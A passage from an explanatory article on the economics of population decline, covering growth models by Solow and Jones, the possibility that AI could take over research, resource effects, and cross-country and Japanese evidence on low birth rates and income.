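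Even a successful group might not prevent a large decline. In the example above, a group that starts with 5% of the population and keeps 75% of its children ends the decline after about three generations, or 90 years. If it starts with 0.1%, the decline lasts about nine generations, or 270 years, and the smallest generation is 14% of the original size.

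## Theory: what a shrinking population does to innovation and income

A shrinking workforce eventually produces less in total, but living standards depend on income per person, which can rise even while total output falls. Economic theory suggests both gains and losses, because fewer people have more machines and land each but come up with fewer new ideas. The gains are modest, while the losses from having fewer ideas start small and keep growing for centuries.

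### More capital and land for each worker

The standard growth model, developed by the economist Robert Solow in the 1950s, takes technological progress as given and focuses on capital, meaning machines, buildings and roads. When the workforce grows, part of each year's investment goes to equipping new workers, which leaves less for improving everyone else's equipment. Economists call this capital dilution. A shrinking workforce has the opposite effect, because the existing capital is shared among fewer workers.

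In the long run, the ratio of capital to yearly output settles at

*K*/*Y* = *s* / (*δ* + *n* + *x*)

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *δ* the share of capital that wears out each year, *n* the growth rate of the workforce and *x* the growth rate of productivity. Suppose people invest 24% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and productivity grows by 1%. With a constant workforce, the capital stock equals four years' output. If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year, the ratio rises to 4.8. When capital earns a third of all income, output per worker depends on the square root of this ratio, so each worker produces about 10% more.

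The demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz have used this argument to defend low fertility, according to *Experts*, an article for Population Connection (Nater 2026). But the gain comes only once. Jones (2022) explains in *The End of Economic Growth?* that capital per worker would keep rising forever only if the workforce shrank faster than capital wore out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year or less, while capital wears out at 3% to 5% or more. In one earlier model, population decline leads to lasting growth, but that model assumes capital never wears out.

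Fewer people also have more land each, which mattered a great deal in the farming economies that Malthus described. Halving the population raises income per person by about a third if land earns 40% of all income, but by less than 4% if land earns 5%. Land still matters in poor countries where many people farm. In *The Effect of Fertility Reduction on Economic Growth*, Ashraf, Weil and Wilde (2013) simulated a switch from the UN's medium fertility projection to its low one in Nigeria. They allowed for land, capital, schooling and the time parents spend on children, and found that lower fertility would raise output per person.

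### Ideas that everyone can use

Solow's model does not explain where technological progress comes from. Later models attribute it to people who discover new ideas. Unlike capital and land, ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once. Jones (2021) points out that only one person can use a barrel of oil or an hour of a surgeon's time, but everyone can use the invention of the mRNA vaccine.

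Geruso and Spears give an even simpler example. Two people who trade an apple for an orange still have one piece of fruit each, but two people who trade one idea each end up with two ideas each. A population of ten billion therefore doesn't have to split its knowledge into smaller shares than a population of one billion, so everyone in a larger population can be richer if it discovers more.

Larger populations may also encourage research by providing more customers. Developing a drug costs about the same whether a thousand people need it or a million, so companies prefer large markets. Geruso and Spears cite work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who studied drug development as the American baby boomers reached middle age and found that a 1% larger market for a type of drug led to 4% more new drugs of that type. This is good evidence that demand affects which drugs companies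 develop, but weaker evidence about the total amount of research, because companies may have moved scientists from one kind of drug to another.

### Jones's ceiling on productivity

Jones asks what happens to growth when the people who find ideas become fewer each year. The main version of the model belongs to the theory of semi-endogenous growth, in which long-run growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of researchers, because ideas get harder to find. Everyone finds some ideas while working, so research depends on the whole population. Productivity *A* grows according to

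d*A*/d*t* = *a* × *N*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

where *N* is the population and *a* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes what extra people add. If it equals 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* at 3, each doubling of productivity makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard, because 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.

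Suppose the population shrinks at a constant rate *η*, so that *N* = *N*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*ηt*</sup>. Future productivity follows in four steps.

1. Today's growth rate is *g* = *a* × *N*<sub>0</sub><sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sub>0</sub><sup>−*β*</sup>.
2. Moving all the *A* terms to one side of the growth equation gives *A*<sup>*β*−1</sup> d*A* = *a* × *N*<sub>0</sub><sup>*λ*</sup> × e<sup>−*ληt*</sup> d*t*.
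3. Integrating both sides from today to year *t* gives (*A*<sup>*β*</sup> − *A*<sub>0</sub><sup>*β*</sup>)/*β* = *a* × *N*<sub>0</sub><sup>*λ*</sup> × (1 − e<sup>−*ληt*</sup>)/(*λη*).
4. Substituting today's growth rate from the first step gives *A* = *A*<sub>0</sub> × [1 + (*βg*/*λη*)(1 − e<sup>−*ληt*</sup>)]<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

The term e<sup>−*ληt*</sup> fades to zero, so productivity approaches a ceiling:

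*A*\* = *A*<sub>0</sub> × (1 + *βg*/*λη*)<sup>1/*β*</sup>

Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year today, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, *β* is 3 and *λ* is 1. The bracket is then 1 + (3 × 0.01)/0.005 = 7, and its cube root is 1.91. Productivity, and with it income per person, therefore never doubles from today's level.

Productivity has a ceiling because a shrinking population does only a limited amount of research. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, all the research it will ever do equals 200 years of research at today's pace. The next table shows productivity over time, with today's level set at 1.

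| Years from now | Population grows 1% a year | Population stays constant | Population shrinks 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| 300 | 3.88 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| In the end | No limit | No limit, but ever slower growth | 1.91 |

After a century, the shrinking population is 39% smaller than the constant one, but its productivity is only 6% lower. Growth slows sharply in both cases, mainly because ideas get harder to find. The productivity loss from depopulation grows slowly and reaches 17% after 300 years.

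In this example, productivity takes about 85 years to get halfway to its ceiling. Jones gives a range of 85 to 133 years for two sets of parameters, which is consistent with a population decline of 0.5% a year. If the population declines by 1% a year, the formula gives about 50 to 75 years.

The ceiling depends on *η* and *β*. The next table shows it as a multiple of today's productivity, again with *g* at 1% and *λ* at 1.

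| Yearly population decline | *β* = 0 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 | *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 54.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The column for *β* = 0 describes the first idea-based growth models, by Paul Romer and others, in which ideas never get harder to find. In those models a constant population has steady growth forever, but a shrinking one still reaches a ceiling, at e<sup>*g*/*η*</sup> times today's level. A shrinking population therefore faces a ceiling whether or not ideas get harder to find, though the height of the ceiling depends on how much harder they get. Slowing the population decline from 1% to 0.5% a year nearly triples the ceiling when *β* is 0, but raises it by only a fifth when *β* is 3.

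### Stagnation or continued growth

Jones calls stagnation in a vanishing population the "Empty Planet" and contrasts it with an "Expanding Cosmos", where population and income both keep growing. The outcome depends on the population's growth rate. If that rate is positive, long-run income per person grows at *λ*/*β* times the rate. If *λ*/*β* is one third, for example, 1% annual population growth produces about 0.33% annual growth in income per person. If the population is constant or shrinking, long-run income growth is zero.

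To find out whether good policy could prevent stagnation, Jones lets people in the model divide their time between work and raising children. They value having descendants but ignore the ideas their children will contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than a government acting in society's interest would want.

The outcome depends on when the government acts. If it acts early, extra people still add enough to the stock of knowledge to justify larger families, and population and income keep growing. If it waits too long, the population becomes so small relative to the stock of knowledge that extra people hardly affect growth. Larger families then no longer seem worthwhile, and the population keeps shrinking even under the best policy.

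This trap is a reason not to assume that a later generation can easily reverse the decline. But the result depends on a particular view of what parents and governments value, and the model leaves out land and other resources that would limit a growing population. A population can't grow forever on a finite planet, so the realistic alternative to stagnation is a stable population. Even then, income would grow more and more slowly. In the worked example, a constant population would take 233 years to double its income and about 1,900 more to double it again. Some writers also see long stagnation as a risk to civilisation.

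### Do ideas get harder to find?

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) tested this premise by comparing research effort with the progress it produced in a range of industries and products. Jones takes two pairs of values from their case studies: *β* is about 3 if *λ* is 1, and about 2 if *λ* is 0.75. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, these values imply a ceiling 60% to 90% above today's income.

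Other research suggests that ideas may not be getting harder to find quite so fast. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2023) cites work by Ekerdt and Wu on self-selection into research, which implies a lower *β*. If the most talented people become researchers first, average talent falls as research expands, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are.

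A lower *β* means faster productivity growth but a larger loss from depopulation. With *β* at 1 instead of 3, productivity in the example rises by 79% over a century instead of 50%, but it ends up 11% below what a constant population would have achieved, compared with 6%. When *β* is high, ideas are very hard to find, so extra people don't help much and losing them matters less.

The link between population and innovation also has some direct support. The economist Michael Peters studied rural Germany after the Second World War, when officials settled more expelled refugees in some places than in others. Eden and Kuruc report that Peters's estimate of a quantity closely related to *λ*/*β* is about 0.5, at the top of the range they use. However, a district that gains people can also attract firms and ideas from other places, which the world as a whole cannot do.

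### Can a larger share of people do research?

Jones's model links ideas to total population, but most people never do research, and a smaller population could train a larger share of its people as researchers. Weil argued in 2024 that having more children is an inefficient way to get more scientists, and that using education policy would be much simpler. Weil also noted that countries near the technological frontier share their discoveries. The technology available to South Koreans in 2075 will therefore depend on the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas, and South Korea's own population decline will hardly affect it.

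That combined population has plenty of untapped talent. Poverty has kept many gifted people in China and India out of research, and other barriers have held back women. Jones calls the search for such people "finding new Einsteins", according to *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a blog post on For Our Posterity. More of this talent is already being used. In a 2018 Wittgenstein Centre projection cited by Weil, the world's population begins to fall in 2075, but the number of people with secondary schooling keeps rising until at least 2100. Smaller families may also help. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2023) note in *Fertility in High-Income Countries* that parents with fewer children tend to spend more on educating each one, although an older population may be less innovative.

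If the share of people doing research can rise to *m* times its current level, this reserve can keep the number of researchers constant for ln(*m*)/*η* years. It runs out sooner if it has to keep productivity growth constant, because that takes a rising number of researchers. With *β* at 3 and *λ* at 1, research effort has to rise by 3% a year to sustain productivity growth of 1%. The next table gives the number of years before the reserve runs out.

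| Possible rise in the share doing research | Constant number of researchers, population shrinking 0.5% a year | 1% growth, constant population | 1% growth, population shrinking 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 139 | 23 | 20 |
| Threefold | 220 | 37 | 31 |
| Tenfold | 461 | 77 | 66 |

A tenfold rise in the share of people doing research could offset the effect of depopulation on the number of researchers for more than four centuries. But it could keep growth at 1% for only 66 years, or 11 years longer if the population stayed constant. Past growth has depended heavily on such temporary sources. *For Our Posterity* reports a calculation that attributes about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth in the United States since the 1950s to gains that cannot continue forever, such as a rising share of people in research.

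The share of people doing research cannot keep rising forever. Geruso and Spears point out that if half of a population of one billion worked on innovation, there would still be fewer innovators than if a tenth of ten billion did. Better education has limits too. Sixteen years of schooling can bring every generation to a high level, but Jones calculates that better skills could replace population growth only if each generation learned steadily more from the same years of schooling. Jones finds no sign of this in the data.

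### If AI does the research

Artificial intelligence could remove the limit altogether by doing research in place of people. Jones described this as a longer-term prospect, but AI systems now do some research with little human help. In Jones's equation, *N*<sup>*λ*</sup> measures research effort, which machines as well as people can supply. The next table applies the equation to four simple cases, with the population shrinking by 0.5% a year and the other values as before.

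| Role of AI | Research effort | Productivity in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shrinks with the population | Stops at 1.9 times today's level |
| Makes people ten times as productive at research | Jumps tenfold, then shrinks | Stops at 3.9 times today's level |
| Replaces people, at a constant scale | Stays constant | Rises without limit, ever more slowly |
| Replaces people, at a scale that grows 3% a year | Grows 3% a year | Grows 1% a year |

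The outcome depends on whether people remain essential to any part of research. If AI can do 90% of the work almost instantly and people must do the rest, each researcher gets about ten times as much done. Research still shrinks with the population, though, and productivity still reaches a ceiling. If AI can do all of the research, the number of people no longer limits technology.

The cost of building and powering computers also matters. Suppose a fixed share of output pays for AI research, AI never gets cheaper, and human workers still produce everything else. As the workforce shrinks, output eventually falls, and so does the amount of research it pays for. If research starts at today's level, productivity levels off at 2.2 times its current value. Productivity can keep growing without a ceiling only if AI gets cheaper or also replaces workers in production.

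*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) simulates production in which AI and automation raise capital's share of income until 2050, at either four or ten times the recent pace. World output and its division between countries are both highly sensitive to the speed of AI progress. The United States produces 14.4% of world output in 2100 in the main projection, but 25.3% with the fastest AI progress. Under the UN's low-fertility variant, the loss of world output in 2100 grows from a tenth to a third. The simulation covers AI as a substitute for workers in production, so it doesn't test whether AI working as researchers could lift Jones's ceiling. According to Nater, the economist Adair Turner also cites automation among the reasons not to fear low fertility.

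The possibility that AI could automate research is a strong objection to Jones's result because depopulation is slow. The world's population will probably not peak for decades, and in the worked example a century of decline after the peak lowers productivity by only 6%. AI would have well over a hundred years to take over research before the shortage of people became severe. If some essential part of research still needed people by then, Jones's result would apply again.

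### Fewer ideas or more resources?

Jones's model omits natural resources, although a smaller population would have more of them per person. Eden and Kuruc combine this effect with the one Jones models. They compare worlds whose populations have settled at different sizes, so their results don't cover the years of decline from one size to another.

In their model, output depends on labour, capital, natural resources and productivity. Nature sets a limit on the total use of resources, whatever the number of people. Productivity grows as in Jones's equation, except that a small share of knowledge gets lost each year. With a constant population, income per person therefore settles at a fixed level. For a population 1% larger, that level is higher by

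(*λ*/*β* − *r*) / (1 − *k*) percent

where *r* is the share of income that natural resources earn and *k* is the share that capital earns. The extra people raise productivity by *λ*/*β* percent, but each person has 1% fewer resources, which costs *r* percent of income. Dividing by 1 − *k* allows for the capital that people accumulate when they are richer.

Eden and Kuruc take *λ*/*β* from the studies of innovation, at 0.2 to 0.5. Natural resources account for 2% to 8% of world income and capital for 30% to 40%. With these values, a 1% larger population raises income per person by 0.17% to 0.8%, and a world that settled at half the population would be 11% to 43% poorer per person. With middle values of 0.3 for *λ*/*β*, 4% for resources and 35% for capital, halving the population lowers income per person by 27% through lost ideas and raises it by 4% through more resources per person, for a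 net loss of 24%.

The result depends most on the small share of income that natural resources earn. This share has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population has doubled, and labour and capital have grown much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. If resources were hard to replace, their owners should have been able to charge more as they became scarcer and take a growing share of income. For resources to outweigh ideas, their share would have to rise from at most 8% to at least 20%.

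This is reasonable evidence about resources that people buy and sell, but weaker evidence about a stable climate or healthy ecosystems, which have no market price. When Eden and Kuruc extend the model to include such benefits, population size still has no effect on nature, but only because they assume that people never use more than nature can replace. If a larger population made overuse more likely, it could do much more harm. Kuruc also argues, in the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), a volume on the American population, that natural resources only weakly constrain living standards. According to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, Budolfson and colleagues find that the benefits of low fertility for the climate come too late to make much difference in the near term.

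Advocates of larger populations sometimes argue that more people would invent ways to save resources before they run out. Weil replies that more people would also use resources up faster. With slower population growth, people have less technology in any given year, but more by the time they have used a given amount of a resource.

The assumption that knowledge gets lost also makes endless depopulation look worse. In Jones's model, productivity stops rising, but in Eden and Kuruc's it would eventually fall, by about a third of a percent for every 1% fall in population if *λ*/*β* is one third. Something like this may have happened in Tasmania, where, as the economist Michael Kremer noted, technology declined over thousands of years. But Kremer thought such losses had limited importance for the world as a whole, and written records make knowledge harder to lose.

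### Adding up the effects on living standards

*How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (Weil 2026) gives the most complete estimate for one country, covering dependency, capital, government debt, natural resources and technology. Weil uses simulations and official projections that change fertility while holding everything else constant, and measures living standards by consumption per person, adjusted for the different needs of each age group. The overall effect of continued low fertility is probably negative but small, and it appears only after a long adjustment.

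The calculations in Weil's 2024 paper and the models above give a rough idea of how large each effect is.

When birth rates stay low for a long time, each worker supports more old people but fewer children. Weil compared two populations with South Korean death rates and stable age structures, one constant in size and the other shrinking by 2% a year, which corresponds to about one child per woman. Consumption per person is 7.5% lower in the shrinking population if everyone has the same needs, and 14.5% lower if people over 65 need 27% more than a working-age adult and people under 20 need 28% less.

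The move from a young population to an old one has a much larger effect. South Korea's age structure alone will lower consumption per person by 27.5% to 32.5% between 2020 and 2050, as large generations retire and smaller ones replace them. Much of this is an earlier gain coming to an end. The growing share of working-age people added 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in income per person from 1975 to 2000. The effect is milder in most places. In advanced economies, Economics Observatory expects ageing to subtract 0.46 percentage points a year from growth in income per person between 2024 and 2050, which would leave income per person about 11% lower in 2050 than it would be with the age structure of 2023.

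By Solow's formula, a workforce that shrinks by 0.5% a year produces about 4% more per worker than one of constant size, because each worker has more capital. Weil notes that this gain applies to a closed economy or to the rich countries as a group. In a single open economy, investors can move their money abroad.

**Debt.** When a population shrinks, earlier generations' debts fall on fewer taxpayers. Weil doubts that this is urgent, because even Japan, with record debt and a shrinking workforce, can borrow at low real interest rates. Higher fertility would not help governments soon. Dettling and Pardue (2026) compare continued low fertility in the United States with an immediate return to replacement, and find that deficits and debt stay on an unsustainable path in both cases. Pensions and health care are a heavier burden than debt. In the euro area, taxes would have to rise by five percentage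 points of national income by 2050 to maintain support for the old.

The effects of resources and technology depend on world population, since countries trade resources and share ideas. The next table combines them with the effects of dependency and capital, comparing a world population that shrinks by 0.5% a year with a constant one. It assumes that age structures have settled, that resources account for 4% of income, and that *β* is 3 and *λ* is 1. The dependency figures interpolate between Weil's results for South Korea.

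| Effect on consumption per person | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 0 to −2% | 0 to −2% |
| Capital | +4% | +4% |
| Resources | +2% | +6% |
| Technology | −6% | −17% |
| Total | About zero | −8% to −10% |

These rough figures are for the world and Weil's estimates are for the United States, but the figures fit the finding of a small effect after a long delay. They also show why economists can disagree strongly about depopulation. For the first century, the gains from capital and resources roughly cancel out the loss of ideas. After that, the loss outweighs the gains, unless AI or a larger share of people working in research makes up for it.

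Weil finds that a return to replacement fertility would lower the American standard of living for several decades, because a child needs food, care and schooling for about 20 years before starting work. The benefits would come so late that their value depends on how much weight people today give to the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth only about $5 today.

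## Evidence from countries and regions with low birth rates

Birth rates have differed widely between countries since 1950, so economists can compare growth in places with more and fewer births. In a 2026 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues find that output per working-age adult grew faster where birth rates had been lower, and that total output was not detectably smaller. This is evidence against the fear that low birth rates soon hold an economy back, but it is much weaker evidence about a world where population shrinks everywhere.

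### Comparing countries

A simple comparison of population growth with income growth would mislead, because rich countries attract migrants and keep people alive longer. The economists therefore used birth rates from 20 years before the period they studied. Babies born in 1950 reached working age around 1970, and their parents could hardly have foreseen how the economy would grow after that. In simplified form, the equation is

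growth from year *t* onward = *α* + *β* × (birth rate in year *t* − 20) + controls + error

where *α* is the same for every country and *β* is the effect of the birth rate. The basic controls are income at the start and the numbers of people aged 20 to 45 and 45 to 70.

The main comparison relates birth rates in 1950 to growth between 1970 and 2020 in 107 countries. A birth rate one percentage point lower, such as three births per 100 people instead of four, was associated with 23 log points more growth in GDP per adult aged 20 to 70. For two countries starting at the same level, that would leave one about 26% ahead of the other. Mexico's birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 percentage points above that of the United States. By this estimate, that difference explains about three-quarters of the gap between the two countries' growth rates since 1970.

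The economists also traced the effect over time and found none before the babies reached working age. Forty years after the births, GDP per working-age adult was 22 log points higher, or about 25%, and after 60 years it was 29 log points higher, or about 34%. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the log points as percentages, 22% and 29%.

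Fifty years after the births, the working-age population was about 15% smaller, but total GDP was about the same. The GDP estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 25% to a gain of about 29%. The economics blogger Noah Smith is therefore right that the data don't show a loss but can't rule one out.

### American local labour markets

The same pattern appears within the United States, across 722 commuting zones (areas in which most residents both live and work). A birth rate one point lower in 1940 went with 15 log points more wage growth between 1960 and 2020, after adjusting wages for workers' age, sex, race and education. The effect is smaller than between countries, probably because local differences in birth rates faded sooner and so changed the workforce less.

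The next table shows how both estimates change with further controls. Each figure is the extra growth, in log points, for a birth rate one point lower, with its 95% margin of error.

| Added controls | Countries, GDP per working-age adult | US commuting zones, wages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 ± 22 | 15 ± 8 |
| Education | 17 ± 22 | 12 ± 6 |
| Urbanisation | 21 ± 22 | 15 ± 8 |
| Region | 17 ± 24 | 13 ± 6 |
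| All of these | 4 ± 24 | 7 ± 4 |

(The last American figure also controls for the shares of jobs in farming and manufacturing.)

The cross-country evidence is suggestive at best. With every control included, the effect almost disappears. Smith considers this a warning sign, since controlling for factors that nobody has measured well, such as the quality of institutions, might remove the rest. Splitting the half-century into two 25-year periods gives a more precise estimate of 22 log points, but this falls to 11 with all controls and is then only borderline significant.

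The American estimate holds up better, but Smith doubts that birth rates caused the difference in wages. Cities such as Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and rapid wage growth after 1970, when talented people and knowledge industries gathered there. Adjusting wages for education does not capture all of that talent. When the economists let each area have its own long-run trend, the effect was still 9 log points, but such a trend cannot account for a concentration of talent that began around 1970. When they also controlled for each area's initial mix of industries, the effect fell to 2 log points, too small to distinguish from zero.

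### Machines in place of young workers

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the faster growth to labour-saving technology. Younger workers do many of the manual tasks that machines can take over. When young workers are scarce, machines that replace them become more profitable, so firms install more of them and inventors design better ones. In the economists' model, the effect of a 1% change in the number of young workers on total output is

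*s* × (1 − *a*/*b*) percent

where *s* is young workers' share of income, *a* measures how strongly new technology reduces the value of an extra young worker, and *b* measures how quickly the gains from more technology diminish.

Suppose *s* is 0.6 and the number of young workers falls by 10%. If technology doesn't respond, output falls by 6%. If *a* is half of *b*, output falls by 3%, and if the two are equal, it doesn't fall at all. If *a* is larger than *b*, output can rise, because the scarcity of young workers pushes investment in technology closer to the best level. Firms in the model otherwise invest too little, since an inventor pays the full cost of a new design but receives only part of the benefit. If new technology instead makes young workers more valuable, scarcity discourages innovation and deepens the loss.

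The response would have to be large, because with labour earning about 60% of income, a workforce 16 log points smaller would directly reduce GDP by 9.6 log points. The economists estimate that productivity was 15 log points higher by then, more than enough to make up the loss. However, they calculate productivity as the output growth that capital and labour don't explain. If GDP holds steady while the workforce shrinks, this measure rises almost automatically, so the estimate is not an independent test.

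Exports and patents provide more direct evidence. Countries with lower birth rates later exported a larger share of high-tech goods. Between 1990 and 2010, the share of patents for information and communication technology rose by 10 percentage points more in countries whose 1970 birth rate was one point lower, and the same comparison across commuting zones gives 14 points. The share of automation patents, which fit the theory most closely, rose by 7 points more in both comparisons, but these estimates are too uncertain to rule out chance. Patents also show where people invent a technology rather than where firms use it.

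The economists tested four other explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts where birth rates are lower | What the economists found |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per worker, as in Solow's model | Lower total GDP and a smaller capital stock | No detectable loss of GDP, and a larger capital stock |
| More women in paid work | More women in the workforce | Fewer across countries, and no clear difference in the US |
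| Better education | More schooling | Less across countries, and slightly more graduates in the US |
| Faster movement from farms to factories | Fewer farm jobs and more factory jobs | Small or uncertain effects across countries, and the reverse in the US |

Education explains little of the American result. A birth rate one point lower was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of graduates, who earn about 75 log points more than other workers. That adds 1.5 log points to average wages, out of a total effect of more than 10.

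The evidence against Solow's model is weaker. The capital estimates are noisy, and the wide interval for total GDP easily includes the loss the model predicts. Part of the gain could therefore be the one-off benefit of sharing capital among fewer workers.

### Soldiers and civilians

Low birth rates make a population smaller and older. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and colleagues compared military and civilian deaths in the Second World War across 31 countries. Military deaths were concentrated among young men, while civilian deaths occurred at all ages.

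Each 1% of its 1935 population that a country lost in military deaths was associated with about 9% higher GDP per person in 1985. Each 1% lost in civilian deaths was associated with about 4% lower GDP per person, though this could be due to chance. The economists conclude that growth came from a scarcity of young workers, not from a smaller population.

The comparison is too small to be decisive. In the 18 countries with data on age, the military effect is half as large and no longer clearly different from zero. Countries that lost many soldiers also went through invasion, defeat or reconstruction, which could have affected later growth. The economist Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues avoided some of these differences by comparing regions within France, and found more labour-saving patents where more soldiers had died in the First World War.

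If the economists are right, the benefit of low birth rates may be temporary. Once the age structure stopped changing, young workers would no longer become scarcer relative to older ones, but any harm from a smaller population would keep growing.

### What national comparisons leave out

Smith's main theoretical objection is that people are customers as well as workers. Firms buy robots because they expect to sell what the robots make, and a smaller population buys less. Smith suggests that immigration usually has little effect on wages because immigrants add to demand as well as to the supply of labour. Acemoglu's own research with Linn on drug development also supports Smith's objection.

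National data can't show how a decline in world population would affect economic growth, because firms can sell abroad. A manufacturer in a country with few young workers can export to countries with many, and can buy machines that engineers elsewhere designed for the world market. If every country's population were shrinking, neither option would make up for the missing customers.

The same is true of ideas. World population more than tripled between 1950 and 2024, and every country could use the discoveries this growing population made. Geruso and Spears cite efficient white LED lighting, which researchers in Japan made possible and people everywhere now use. In Jones's model, this worldwide supply of ideas eventually dries up.

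The method cannot detect such a loss because the term *α* in the equation includes everything that affects all countries equally, such as the pace of world discovery. Suppose ideas from the whole world add 2 percentage points a year to every country's growth, and low birth rates add another 0.5 points in some countries. The comparison would correctly show the 0.5-point effect of low birth rates. If low birth rates everywhere then cut the contribution of world ideas to 1 point, every country would grow more slowly than before, but those with the lowest birth rates would still grow 0.5 points faster than the others.

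Today's birth rates are also much lower than most of those in the data. Smith quotes Fernández-Villaverde as saying that about 40% of a population remains after a century at 1.56 children per woman, but only about 3.5% at 0.75. Evidence from countries near the higher rate may not apply to those near the lower one. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves warn that ageing and decline will be much faster in the coming decades, particularly in China, where the working-age population could fall from a peak of one billion to about 300 million by 2100, according to MIT.

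Other studies have found that ageing slows growth. The economist Nicole Maestas and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in the share of a state's population aged 60 and over reduces its GDP per person by about 5.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this effect nearly vanishes without controls for each state's industries. But their own results are also sensitive to such controls, which lower their estimated effect on American wages over 30 years from 11 to 7 log points.

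The economist Fumio Hayashi found that, among 52 countries that had completed the demographic transition, those with older populations had slower economic growth between 1990 and 2020. This could mean that lower birth rates help countries with young populations but harm those with old ones. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the effect disappears when they measure how fast a country's population aged instead of how old it was. In their own data for these countries, low birth rates were still associated with faster growth.

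China's one-child policy applied only to the Han majority, so researchers could study its effects by comparing provinces. The economists Hongbin Li and Junsen Zhang found that from 1978 to 1998, the economy grew faster in provinces where more of the people were Han. But they had only 28 provinces to compare, and China's population as a whole was still growing.

### Where populations have fallen

Japan is the best test of an economy with a shrinking population, because it has had little immigration. Its working-age population has fallen by about 17% since 1995 (Ogawa and Mori, 2026, *How an Economy Shrinks in Space*). Output per working-age adult had to rise by about 20% over that period to keep total output constant.

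Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, argue that output per person has become a misleading measure of productivity in ageing economies. They divide output by the number of people aged 15 to 64 instead. By this measure, Japan kept pace with the United States in the two decades before the pandemic, despite its reputation for stagnation. Japan is therefore good evidence that productivity can rise while the workforce shrinks.

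Output per working-age adult makes countries where many people work past 64 look more productive than they are, because it includes what these older workers produce but doesn't count them as workers. It also leaves out the cost of supporting retired people. If output per working-age adult rises by 30% while the working-age share of the population falls from 68% to 60%, output per person rises by only about 15%. Smith objects to the measure because living standards depend on output per person.

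Japan also had the advantage of trading with a growing world. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* notes that China's population has also been shrinking, but for only four years. That is too short a time to show much about the long-run effects.

Eastern Europe has had steeper declines. Bulgaria, Latvia and Lithuania have each lost more than a fifth of their people since about 1990, yet income per person has risen substantially. Incomes can therefore rise while a population falls, but the effect of low birth rates in these countries cannot be separated from the effects of emigration and economic change, which are closely tied to both population and income. People leave when wages are low, so a weak economy can cause population decline as well as result from it. Incomes also rose as these countries moved to market economies and joined the European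 Union.

Emigration can change average income without making anyone richer or poorer. If 80 workers earn €10,000 a year and 20 earn €5,000, the average is €9,000. If the 20 low earners leave, it rises to €10,000. If high earners leave instead, the average falls. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using past birth rates, but their estimates come mostly from countries whose populations were growing.

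Immigration complicates the evidence in western Europe. Ogawa and Mori note that the working-age populations of Italy and Germany began to shrink in the 1990s, then partly recovered because of immigration. Immigration has also kept Spain's working-age population near its peak, although the country's fertility is as low as Italy's.

### Why small towns lose more

National averages can hide severe local decline. Every industry that Ogawa and Mori tracked in Japan in 2009 still existed somewhere in the country in 2021, but many had disappeared from smaller cities. They attribute this to the minimum population each type of business needs. Bakeries and funeral services need about 30,000 people, lawyers and wedding halls about 50,000, and television production about a million.

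Many everyday services need a similar minimum population, so a small city that loses people can lose several services at once, while a large city loses only a few specialised industries, one at a time. Among Japan's 448 urban areas, smaller ones lost a larger share of their industries. In cities of 10,000 to 30,000 people, 26% of the industries that left had no related industry remaining nearby, compared with 1% in cities of over a million. Workers who lose their jobs in these small cities must often take a lower-paid job or move.

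The yearly net inflow of people in their twenties to the Tokyo area rose from about 62,000 in 2010 to more than 110,000 by 2023–25, while inflows to Osaka, Nagoya and Fukuoka levelled off or reversed. Small cities therefore lose people through both low birth rates and migration.

Population decline is only one reason small Japanese cities have lost industries. They were already losing them in the 1980s, and deindustrialisation and high-speed rail also drew activity away. Ogawa and Mori don't separate these effects, but they find a similar pattern in South Korea, the other country they studied whose workforce is shrinking fast enough for a comparison.

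The American results are consistent with a divide between large and small places. Acemoglu and colleagues find a wage effect of 15 log points in their main estimate, which weights commuting zones by population. The effect falls to 5 when they count every zone equally, because it is much weaker in smaller areas. Small towns may therefore gain little from labour-saving technology, even if large cities benefit.

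Those who stay also each pay a larger share of fixed costs. If a water network costs €10 million a year to run and serves 50,000 people, each pays €200. If the population falls to 30,000, each pays €333 for the same service. Geruso and Spears make the same point about trains and buses, which cannot operate without enough passengers.

Ogawa and Mori argue that job subsidies cannot bring back a business that has too few customers. They suggest concentrating a shrinking population in places large enough to support daily services. This would lower costs per person, but some people would have to leave their communities, and those who stayed would have fewer services.

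### Fewer children, more education

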